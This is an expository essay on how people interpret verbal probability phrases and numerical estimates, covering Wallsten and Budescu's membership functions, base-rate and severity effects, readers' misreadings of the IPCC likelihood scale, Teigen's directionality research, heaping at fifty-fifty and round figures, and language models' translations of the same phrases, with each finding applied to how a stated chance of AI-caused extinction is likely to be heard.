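If an experimenter asks Ana what number "possible" means, she could reasonably answer 30% or 40%. But she also finds the word a fair description of a 10% chance and a good description of a 50% chance, which a single number would leave out. If only ratings of at least 0.5 count as a fit, "possible" covers everything from 10% to 50% for her.

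Real participants' functions were often about this wide. Wallsten and Budescu report that the typical person's range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Only a few phrases, such as "tossup", had a narrow meaning. The functions also differed in shape. For "unlikely", about two thirds rose to a peak above zero and then fell, while a quarter were highest at the bottom of the scale and fell from there. People whose functions only fell would consider 1% a better example of "unlikely" than 10%, and many of the others would not. Some of this difference may be an artifact, because the experiments often left out probabilities very close to zero.

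These ratings also predict behavior in other tasks, which suggests that people don't just make them up to satisfy the experimenter. In one test, participants had to decide quickly which of two probabilities was larger, with each given as a word or a number. A model that used membership functions predicted their reaction times 70% better than a similar model without them. In another test, the functions were broadly consistent with how much people bid for lotteries whose odds other participants had described in words.

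Wallsten and Budescu assume that people keep the whole range of values in mind when they can, and narrow it to a single value only when a task requires one. If they are right, some percentages given for AI catastrophe may begin as phrases. A researcher who thinks of the danger as "quite possible" might narrow that to 10% or 20% because an interviewer wants a number. The number would still reflect the researcher's belief, but that belief would be much less exact than the number makes it appear.

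Figures can be vague for listeners too. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which the meanings of numbers were imprecise and varied with context. They expected people to take a number as fairly precise if it came from extensive records of how often something had happened, and less so if it came from someone's judgment, but knew of no experiment that had tested this. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners usually take round numbers as approximate, and that a speaker can round 52 to "50" without misleading anyone but may seem misleading if they say "52" when the figure is 50.

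### How common the event is

People translate the same phrase into a higher number when it describes a common event. They seem to combine the phrase with the event's base rate (how often it happens in general) without noticing. Wallsten and Budescu give the example of a forecast that snow is "probable" in the mountains of North Carolina, which people translate into a higher number for December than for October.

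Even people who work with official definitions of probability phrases can interpret them differently depending on the context. By the mid-1980s the US National Weather Service had its forecasters use "slight chance" for a 10 or 20% probability of rain or snow, "chance" for 30 to 50%, and "likely" for 60 or 70%. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, professional weather forecasters interpreted such phrases in medical situations. On average, they took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken to mean 39%. They took a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%, which would be a "slight chance" in a weather forecast. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that the meanings of such phrases "cannot be legislated".

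The ankle and the flu shot also differ in how serious the outcome is, which can change how people read a phrase. A second experiment therefore gave students matched scenarios with similar content that differed only in how probable another group had judged the event beforehand. The base rate still strongly affected how students read neutral terms such as "possible" and terms above neutral.

Human extinction has no agreed base rate because, as Hájek objected, nothing settles what kind of event to class it with. Listeners would still start from a base rate, as the weather forecasters did, but they would agree on it much less, so two of them may hear very different numbers in "a real possibility". Nobody in these experiments translated phrases about extinction, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

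Context also tends to increase disagreement. Beyth-Marom's political forecasters and a group of Norwegian students both disagreed more about the numbers most phrases stood for when they read the phrases in a specific context than when they read them alone. Studies that use bare lists of phrases may therefore understate how much readers of a real warning will disagree.

### Words to give, figures to receive

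People mostly prefer to state probabilities in words and to receive them as numbers. Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1993 survey of 442 students, including trainee nurses and business students, in which 65% preferred to give their own judgments in words and 70% preferred to receive other people's as figures. About 35% had both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to give figures and receive words. Students who favored words found them easier, more natural and more personal, and those who favored figures wanted precision.

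It makes sense for people to prefer words when speaking and numbers when listening. Speakers know that their own opinion is vague, and words let them convey that. Listeners know that other people use words differently, and they hope a number will at least show roughly where the speaker stands. They have reason to worry about misreading words, because in two experiments people who received verbal forecasts placed them closer to 50% than the senders had intended. A speaker who used a phrase to mean 10% would probably be heard as meaning something higher.

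The survey also suggested that speakers become willing to use figures when they have solid evidence or when the occasion is important enough to justify the effort. Few occasions are more important than a forecast of human extinction, but the evidence for such a forecast is far from solid. A figure might therefore show mainly that the speaker considers the question important.

Not everyone prefers to give probabilities in words. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence tended to prefer numbers, especially when the consequences were serious. The evidence from intelligence is more mixed than those studies suggest. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit that put numbers beside its verbal judgments from 2004 to 2011, writing for example that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, partly because they worried about false precision,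 but later got used to the numbers. In medicine, an earlier study found the more familiar pattern, in which physicians preferred to give words and patients preferred to receive numbers.

Having to give a number instead of a phrase doesn't seem to make people's judgments much better or worse. The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people reason more accurately in words, because they have been arguing in words for far longer than they have been calculating probabilities. Wallsten, Budescu and others repeated his experiments with closer controls and found that people did about equally well with words and numbers. When participants judged whether statements about geography, history and population were true, they were slightly more overconfident in words. An interviewer who insists on a number from an AI researcher therefore probably gets much the same opinion the researcher would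 have given in words, in a form that is easier to compare and quote.

### How language models translate the phrases

Language models learn from text that people have written, and they turn probability phrases into numbers much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including several versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to put a number on each of 11 phrases ten times. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as the averages in Mosteller and Youtz's review, and they disagreed most about "possible". But they generally gave higher figures than people did, averaging about 51% for "possible" compared with 37%. They also treated opposites more symmetrically. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, as the halving rule predicts for a "likely" of 70%, while the models' add up to about 96%. A person who reads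 a chatbot's "unlikely" as people usually mean it may therefore assume a lower risk than the figure the model itself gives the word.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate conversation, turn the phrase back into a number. For the best models, the second number was within about 5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

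A model can translate a phrase into a sensible number when asked and still use the phrase differently in its own answers. Eikema and colleagues tested whether the phrases three small open models used matched how consistently each model gave the same answer to a question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relationship, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and no higher than 0.59 when told to express uncertainty. Further training raised the best score to 0.79. Duan and colleagues instead estimated the probability each phrase stood for from how often the answers containing it were correct. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered science questions, "very likely" stood for about 36%, compared with 85% for human readers, and "almost certain" stood for 68%, compared with 92%. Their estimate for "likely" was zero, which probably reflects the fitting method or a shortage of examples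 more than what the model meant by the word.

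## The climate panel's fixed vocabulary and how readers understood it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Journalists tend to quote the sentence in each of its big reports about how sure the panel is that people are causing global warming. The panel called this "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. These phrases meant chances above 66%, 90% and 95% respectively, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Kent never got a standard glossary into the American estimates, but the panel prints one in its reports. Psychologists have used those reports to test how much a published definition helps readers.

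### Overlapping bands

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the panel's rules for authors. It defines seven probability phrases and allows three more, which have asterisks in the table below.

| Phrase | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
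| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap because most of the phrases set only a minimum or a maximum. "Likely" means at least 66%, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". This helps a committee agree on wording, because an author who puts the chance at 70% and another who puts it at 95% can both accept "likely". The boundaries are also officially "fuzzy", which should spare authors from arguing about whether 65% qualifies.

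The overlap between the panel's phrases may confuse readers. In ordinary conversation, "likely" suggests that "very likely" would be too strong, so a reader could reasonably take the panel's "likely" to mean between 66% and 90%. On the panel's scale, a 10% chance is "unlikely" and also at the limit of "very unlikely", while a 0.5% chance fits four different phrases. The American and British intelligence scales avoid the problem by giving each phrase its own band. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give a range such as 90–95% when they know enough to do so.

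### A separate scale for confidence

Like the intelligence agencies, the panel rates the basis for a judgment separately from its probability. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". They use no formula for this, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading the result as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%.

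Authors are supposed to give a likelihood only when their confidence in it is high or very high. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level.

A panel on AI that followed these rules would probably not publish a percentage for the chance of catastrophe, because researchers disagree widely and have no record of similar cases. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to cover improbable outcomes with very large effects, and to put numbers on them where possible. It is hard to see how authors could satisfy both instructions for human extinction.

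They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, to keep the group from settling too quickly on a shared view. If Kent's Board had done this in 1951, its members would have seen that their estimates ranged from 20% to 80% before they approved "serious possibility".

The panel's authors have found the system hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?* examines three special reports that the panel published after its fifth assessment. It mentions criticism that authors had used the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

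### Illinois volunteers and the 2007 report

In the first of a series of experiments, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. In one sentence, the panel called it "very likely" that extreme heat and heavy rain would keep becoming more common. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors had intended, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

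The experiment had four groups. The control group saw only the sentences, like readers who had never noticed the panel's definitions. The translation group saw the official table first and could reopen it at any time with a click. The other two groups saw a range printed beside the phrase in every sentence. One saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower one, 5 or 10 points wide.

In the control group, about 75% of participants gave "very likely" a probability outside its official range, and 79% did so for "very unlikely". In the translation group, which could open the table with one click, the shares were still 58% and 67%. Readers erred toward the middle of the scale, taking "very likely" as less probable than the panel meant and "very unlikely" as more probable. They also put phrases in the wrong order, for example by rating "likely" above "very likely", an average of 1.8 times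 per person in the control group and 1.7 in the translation group. Defining the phrases helped somewhat, but readers still often misread them, even when they had just read the definitions.

Printing the range in the sentence worked better. The table below compares the two groups whose sentences contained only words with the two whose sentences also gave a range.

| Phrase | Official band in 2007 | Median, words only | Median, words and range |
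|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the median reader didn't distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Across all the phrases, the share of readers' figures outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence included the range. Narrower ranges didn't reduce that share much further, but readers evidently noticed the added precision, because their own ranges narrowed too. For "very likely", the typical gap between a person's lowest and highest figures was 11 points with the narrow range and 23 with the official one.

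The panel chose words partly because its authors disagree and a single phrase can cover all their views. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree more than the authors do. A quarter of their participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. The researchers find it hard to believe that any panel author had such a low figure in mind for, for example, the claim that recent decades were the warmest half-century in 500 years.

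The wording of the test sentences may partly explain the result for "unlikely". The panel's report didn't contain enough low-probability phrases, so the experimenters rewrote four sentences, and some became double negatives, such as one saying it is unlikely that future tropical cyclones "will not become more intense". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked British participants to translate "it is unlikely that" in climate forecasts into percentages, and the averages in two experiments were 19% and 24%, well inside the official band. Double negatives are a weaker explanation for "very unlikely", because only one of its three sentences had one and answers didn't differ systematically between sentences with the same phrase.

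The panel itself rarely uses its phrases for low probabilities. By Juanchich and colleagues' count, its sixth assessment used "likely" 26 times more often than "unlikely". But anyone describing a 5 or 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the panel's vocabulary would have to use one of the low-probability phrases.

### The same test in 24 countries

The first experiment was conducted in English on an Illinois campus, so its results might not apply to other populations or languages. The team repeated it with a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012 and published a much larger version in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes the larger study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences containing probability phrases. Half the design followed the panel's own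 practice of providing a table to translate the phrases, and the other half put the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people placed the phrases closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones gives averages from the team's research of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 62% in the 2007 finding on human-caused warming thinks there is a 38% chance that the panel is wrong, when the panel meant at most 10%.

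Printing the official range roughly doubled the share of answers that fell inside it for the two extreme phrases, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to about 37% for "very likely". Averaged over the four phrases, the share rose from 27% to 40%. Printing the range also made answers more similar across languages.

This is a large gain for a few extra characters. The panel put its definitions in a footnote to the summary for policymakers and in a box in the longer technical report, so readers have to look for them and journalists can easily omit them when quoting a sentence. The New York Times and The Washington Post added a figure when they reported the panel's 2013 phrase "extremely likely", according to Mother Jones, but ABC News ran a clip of a panel official saying the phrase and gave no number.

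Still, about 60% of answers fell outside the range even when the sentence stated it. Vague wording can't explain why someone would read "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answer 70%. Buck Shlegeris's "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" uses the same format. The number should bring listeners' interpretations closer to 20%, but this evidence suggests that many would still think he meant a different figure.

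### Why readers drift toward the middle

Ordinary English usage explains part of the difference between readers' interpretations and the panel's definitions. Outside climate reports, people take "very likely" to mean about 85% on average, which is below the panel's minimum of 90%.

Mistakes also push averages toward the middle, because an answer near one end of the scale has much more room to be wrong toward the other. Suppose careful readers take "very likely" as 95% and careless ones answer at random, averaging 50%. If a fifth of readers are careless, the overall average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. For the average to fall to 62%, nearly three quarters of readers would have to answer at random, which is hard to believe of people who could otherwise follow the task.

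Readers may also discount the source. A person who only half trusts the panel might give equal weight to its 95% and to their own estimate of 50%, and arrive at 72.5%, close to the 70% that most people in the large study reported. The question was what the authors meant, so readers' own views shouldn't have affected their answers, but people may find it hard to say "they mean 95%" about a claim they doubt. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, that readers' beliefs "colour their estimates".

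The evidence is mixed on whether people's views on climate change affect how they interpret the phrases. In the Illinois experiment, people who were more concerned about the environment tended to give higher figures for "very likely", but not for the other phrases, and Budescu and colleagues concluded that overall attitudes to climate change did not explain the spread in answers. In the 2012 national sample, interpretations were correlated with people's ideology and their views on climate change. University volunteers probably differ less in their politics than the country as a whole, so the smaller Illinois study could easily have missed the connection. Printing the numerical ranges helped in the national sample regardless of people's views.

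People also read verbal forecasts as closer to 50% in laboratory tasks unrelated to climate, so distrust of climate scientists can't be the whole explanation. But distrust could matter more for AI. A listener who discounts a warning stays closer to their earlier belief, which for human extinction may be close to zero. If someone who starts at 0% hears a researcher say 10%, and half trusts the researcher, they end up at 5%. Vague wording might raise the same listener's estimate toward the middle while distrust lowers it, and a survey that asked only for the final number could not separate the two effects.

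### Fitting the definitions to the readers

The panel could also change its definitions to match how people already talk. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used the American answers from the large survey to work out which boundaries would best fit everyday usage. They found that the panel's bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow and too close to the ends of the scale. When they applied the new boundaries to the British and Australian answers, about 40% were in the right band, compared with 26% under the panel's definitions.

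Some of that gain is automatic, since a wider band includes more answers even if readers understand the sentence no better. A wider band is also less precise. If "very likely" started at 80%, authors who were 95% sure would need another way to say so. Budescu wants to solve this by combining the two remedies. The panel would adopt bands that follow ordinary usage and don't overlap, print a range beside every phrase, and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example from "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)".

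## What "a small chance" and "fifty-fifty" say besides a probability

The climate panel defines how probable an outcome must be for its authors to call it "likely" or "unlikely", but listeners take more than a probability from such words. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) recalls telling a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and a top prize of $1,000. When he asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …" with an amount, 80% wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again when the sentence began "it is almost impossible to win …". Both phrases described the same one in a thousand chance, but "possible" sounds like a reason to buy a ticket and "almost impossible" sounds like a reason not to.

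### Direction

Teigen calls this difference directionality, or direction for short. Phrases such as "a chance" and "possible" point the listener toward the event happening, while "doubtful", "uncertain" and "unlikely" point toward it not happening. In a 1987 talk, he used two imaginary forecasters to show that direction is separate from the size of the probability. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said this was "not quite certain". About two thirds of people thought "not quite certain" implied the higher probability. Another group was told that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. About two thirds chose the one who had said "possible", even though most of the first group thought that phrase implied the lower probability.

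In the 1990s Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun developed a simple test of a phrase's direction, in which people finish a sentence containing it. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. They complete "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People disagree widely about the probability a phrase stands for, but they almost always agree about its direction.

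Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, examined whether direction also changes the advice people give. A later review of this research, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), describes one of their experiments, about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, only a third did. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. Among other participants, who received only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

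Listeners may be right to treat direction as a kind of advice, because speakers choose it for a reason. Juanchich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" if someone else had just estimated 50%, and "a chance" if the earlier estimate was 10%. An AI researcher who thinks the public ignores the risk of extinction might therefore speak of "a real chance", then tell a colleague who puts the risk at 90% that it is "far from certain", with the same probability in mind both times.

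Small changes in wording can reverse whether a probability phrase points to reasons for an event or against it. Juanchich and colleagues had 301 British participants translate low-probability phrases about climate events into percentages. In a separate task, participants completed a flood forecast with either a reason for a flood ("It is close to the river") or a reason against one ("It is far from the river").

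| Phrase | Average translation | Share choosing the reason against a flood |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% |

The researchers found a similar contrast between "a small chance" and "the chance is small". So "There is a small chance that AI kills everyone" and "The chance that AI kills everyone is small" probably point in opposite directions, though a journalist might easily replace one with the other.

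The direction of a phrase also affected how much scientific support people thought a forecast had. In another experiment, participants who read that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3 °C guessed, on average, that 42 of 100 scientists would agree with the forecast. For "a small probability" the average guess was 59. People seem to hear "unlikely" as a denial of someone else's claim. If a researcher calls extinction "unlikely" to report a low but worrying probability, listeners may conclude that experts disagree about whether there is any danger.

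The evidence is less consistent on whether direction changes how worried people are. The 3 °C forecasts caused about the same concern whichever phrase participants read, but in a later experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

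### "Can" and the worst case

People often talk about risks without using the standard probability phrases. When Teigen and his colleagues asked people why activities such as mountain climbing were risky, they always mentioned how bad the result could be, but mentioned its probability in less than 10 to 15% of cases. They mostly said "can", as in "you can fall and be killed". "Can" fits any degree of risk, and it rarely appears in lists that translate words into numbers.

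The word "can" does, however, suggest an extreme outcome. In one experiment, participants saw that the batteries in a test had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked how long such a battery "can" last, they typically answered 3.5 hours, even if only 5 or 10% had lasted that long. They treated "possible" similarly. "AI can kill everyone" may likewise sound like a description of the worst case, without a claim about its probability.

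For "unlikely", people often chose values that had never occurred. If forecasts put sea-level rise at 50 to 90 cm, they would give 1 meter as an improbable rise. The chance of such a rise is close to zero, yet similar participants usually give a figure well above that when asked to translate "improbable" directly into a probability. Teigen thinks people switch between several ideas of uncertainty depending on how the researcher asks. This is a problem for attempts to standardize the phrases, because a reader could know the official percentage for "unlikely" and still picture a value outside the forecast range.

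### Severe outcomes

People also translate a phrase into a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people to imagine a doctor using the same phrase about different medical conditions and to estimate the probability the doctor had in mind. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* gives the example of a "slight chance" of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Participants' estimates depended on both the severity of the condition and its base rate, but these did not explain all the differences between contexts.

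Base rates make the severity effect hard to isolate. Skin cancer is worse than warts but also rarer, so its severity should raise the probability people assign to a phrase, while its rarity should lower it. The two effects could cancel out, and an experimenter who compared only these conditions might conclude that neither mattered. Ulmer and colleagues cite several studies that took base rates into account, including Harris and Corner's 2011 study of environmental risks. In these studies, people still assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when the consequences were more severe.

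*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found the same effect among professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia when they converted other people's warnings into numerical likelihoods. The warnings came from a risk matrix, a grid meant to keep a hazard's likelihood separate from the harm it would do. Preliminary evidence suggests that the forecasters were unaware that severity was influencing the likelihoods in their own warnings.

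The reason for the effect is still uncertain. Weber and Hilton suggested that severe events draw people's attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". Another explanation is that underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people lean toward the higher figure. Both tendencies would raise the probability that listeners infer from "a small chance of human extinction". But assuming a very low base rate for extinction would lower it, and these experiments don't show which influence would be stronger.

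### Phrases as tact

A third explanation is that listeners think the speaker is breaking bad news gently. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) gives the example "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you", in which "possibly" doesn't express much doubt. Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested the idea with 810 people in France, who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, but everyone in the final sample considered deafness worse.

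Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to be tactful. Only 17% chose tact when the condition was insomnia, compared with 60% when it was deafness. The table gives the average of the best-matching probabilities.

| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
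|---|---|---|
| He wasn't sure | 57% | 55% |
| He was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Once participants had decided why the doctor used the word, the condition hardly affected their estimates. If only 17% had attributed the word to tact in the case of deafness, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 0.83 × 55 + 0.17 × 74 = 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases showed no severity effect.

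These results fit the tact explanation very well, but they don't prove it. Participants judged for themselves why the doctor said "possibly", and someone who already thought he was nearly sure of the deafness would naturally call the word tactful. Participants' belief that he was being tactful could therefore be a result of their higher probability estimates as well as a cause of them.

It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to AI. A forecast of human extinction doesn't embarrass any one listener as a diagnosis might. Still, a listener could suspect that a researcher is softening the news to avoid causing panic or sounding like a crank. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that listeners who assumed a speaker was polite or cautious adjusted the numerical meaning of the speaker's words. Such a listener might take "a small chance" from a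 cautious scientist to mean that the scientist privately thinks the risk is much higher. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the power of their products would presumably adjust downward.

### "Fifty-fifty" and "I don't know"

Asking for figures does not remove all of these problems, because people can use a figure as a phrase. In some surveys that ask for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, an oddly large number of respondents answer 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that many of these answers came from the way the survey asked for a probability. The excess appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options.

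Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people write "50" because they mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they have no idea. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) describes such people as using the number to express the phrase, without intending a probability of 50%. A researcher who records their answer as 0.5 mistakes an admission of ignorance for an alarmingly high estimate.

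A few such answers can change an average a lot. Suppose that 80 of 100 people put the chance of some disaster at 5%, and the other 20 write "50" because they don't know. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%, nearly three times the estimate of everyone who had one. The median is still 5%, which is one reason to prefer medians for questions that many respondents find hard to answer.

Discarding every 50 wouldn't solve the problem, because some people do think the odds are even, as Geoffrey Irving does about AI extinction. People with no idea also give other answers. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a study of probabilities in survey data, found that at least 30% of the answers it identified as uninformative were figures other than 50. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction could just as well say "ten percent", especially if they have heard other people say it.

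The wording of a question can change people's answers even when they have all they need to calculate the probability. Teigen showed people a gambling wheel divided into sectors of different sizes. When he asked for the probability that the wheel would stop on their chosen sector, 97% correctly gave the sector's share of the wheel. When he asked how certain they were, only 57% did. The word "certain" seems to have led many of them to report a feeling instead.

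### Round figures and exact-looking ones

Answers tend to cluster on round figures, a pattern called heaping, and 50 is the most conspicuous case. *What can we learn from the fifties?* calls the frequency of 50s a particular embarrassment to researchers who use survey probabilities to study how people make decisions. Other round figures are common for less troubling reasons. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of 5 as round, so even "65 percent" is often an approximation. Speakers round for simplicity, and also when they don't know the exact value and want to commit themselves less.

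The range a round figure covers depends on which other figures the speaker would have considered. Someone who rounds to the nearest multiple of 5 says "10%" for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. Someone who rounds to the nearest multiple of 10 says it for anything from 5% to 15%, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. At 50%, the same rounding covers 45% to 55%, a much smaller proportional difference. A person's other answers can show how coarsely they round. If they also say 3% and 12%, they probably mean 10% fairly exactly, but if their other answers are all 20%, 50% or 90%, they probably don't.

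A figure such as 17% gives a different impression because people expect speakers to be only as precise as they need to be. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of cooperative conversation. "Fifteen" and "twenty" are easier to say and remember, so a listener who hears "seventeen" will assume the speaker had a reason for choosing it, most likely a calculation. That assumption can be wrong, since a speaker can add decimals to a guess. Even a real calculation may rest on guessed inputs, as with the p(doom) of 17.42%.

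Precision can make an estimate seem either more or less believable. In an early study by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. But when he asked a second, similar group which of the two they would be more skeptical about, they also chose the precise one. People seem to expect precision in some fields, such as medicine, and distrust it in others, such as political forecasting. In studies of weather and climate forecasts, people trusted single figures less than ranges. Estimating the risk of AI extinction seems closer to political forecasting, and a listener might take "17 percent" as a sign of careful work or of a speaker who doesn't realize how little anyone knows.

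### "Exactly" or "at least"

A figure can also be a minimum. When asked how long the batteries in Teigen's example "will" last, people answered 1.5 hours, the shortest time in the test, meaning that the batteries would last at least that long. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* suggests this habit may be one reason people who read moral dilemmas did not treat the stated outcomes as certain, even though the instructions seemed to ask them to.

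The word "certain" has a similar effect. People are more willing to take "Jack has two cars" to mean exactly two than "It is certain that Jack has two cars", which can mean two or more. They also find the plain statement more believable. A bare figure therefore seems to mean "exactly" (or "about", if it is round) unless something in the sentence turns it into a minimum. These experiments were about hours and cars, and people may treat probabilities somewhat differently.

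"At least" and "more than" make the minimum explicit, and they also draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen. In an experiment that Teigen describes, some people read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, and mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Others read that the chance was "under 50%", and mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A probability of 40% fits both descriptions. People also think speakers agree more when both give a minimum or both give a maximum, even if a minimum and a maximum would be compatible. An AI researcher who says "more than 5%" and another who says "less than 20%" could both have 10% in mind, but an audience would probably think they disagree.

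Listeners who hear "at least 10 percent" have reason to assume that the speaker's estimate isn't far above 10, even though the phrase allows any figure up to 100. They would expect a speaker who believed 60 percent to say "at least 50 percent". People also ordinarily say "more than" when they don't know or don't need an exact number. Teigen counted such expressions in Google News and found "more than" with percentages of every size, while "less than" appeared mostly with low ones. A speaker who says "more than" may want to stress how large the figure is, or may just have picked the nearest round number.

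### What "there is a ten percent chance" probably conveys

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI, so what follows is an inference from forecasts about climate, illness and other subjects. Although it contains a figure, "There is a ten percent chance that AI kills everyone" has the same form as "There is a small chance", so it probably has the same direction.

The closest evidence comes from one of Juanchich and colleagues' experiments, with 802 British participants. Among those who read "There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C", 79% said that the statement drew attention to the possibility that it might happen. Only 34% said so of "It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C", although the climate panel defines "unlikely" as anything up to 33%. A single figure of 10% is lower than most of the 10–33% range, and lower figures generally draw less attention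 to the possibility of the event. When people explained why a team had a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success only about half the time. But for undesirable outcomes, which would include extinction, reasons for the event stayed in the majority at lower percentages.

Speakers could reverse the emphasis without changing the estimate. Teigen notes that a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds quite alarming, while an 80% chance of no pandemic is more reassuring. Likewise, a researcher could say there is a ninety percent chance that AI doesn't kill everyone. Few people put it this way, which suggests they want listeners to think about the danger, as one would expect if the figure were a threshold claim or a marker of seriousness. This is weak evidence, though, because people normally state the probability of the event they are discussing, even when they are giving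 a careful estimate.

Because ten is a round number, listeners would probably take it as approximate, perhaps as anything from 5 to 15 percent. They have less reason to hear it as "at least ten percent," since the sentence states no minimum and people tend to take plain numbers at face value. But a listener who thinks scientists are cautious, or are trying not to frighten anyone, might hear ten percent as the least the speaker was willing to admit. Adding "at least" would make that reading almost unavoidable.

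Even listeners who agree on the number may not feel equally certain that the event will happen. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people numerical forecasts from experts and had them rate how certain the event seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings changed with the context, partly according to how typical the event seemed of the situation. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes a similar case about the chance of catching malaria on a trip. People who thought the trip was to Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely", and those who thought it was to Calcutta later remembered a higher probability.

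Most people associate malaria with Calcutta more than with Honolulu. An AI turning on its makers is a familiar film plot, and ten percent may feel like a higher chance to someone who thinks of those films than to someone who thinks of a chatbot that gets train times wrong. Both people could repeat the figure correctly if a pollster asked what the researcher had said.

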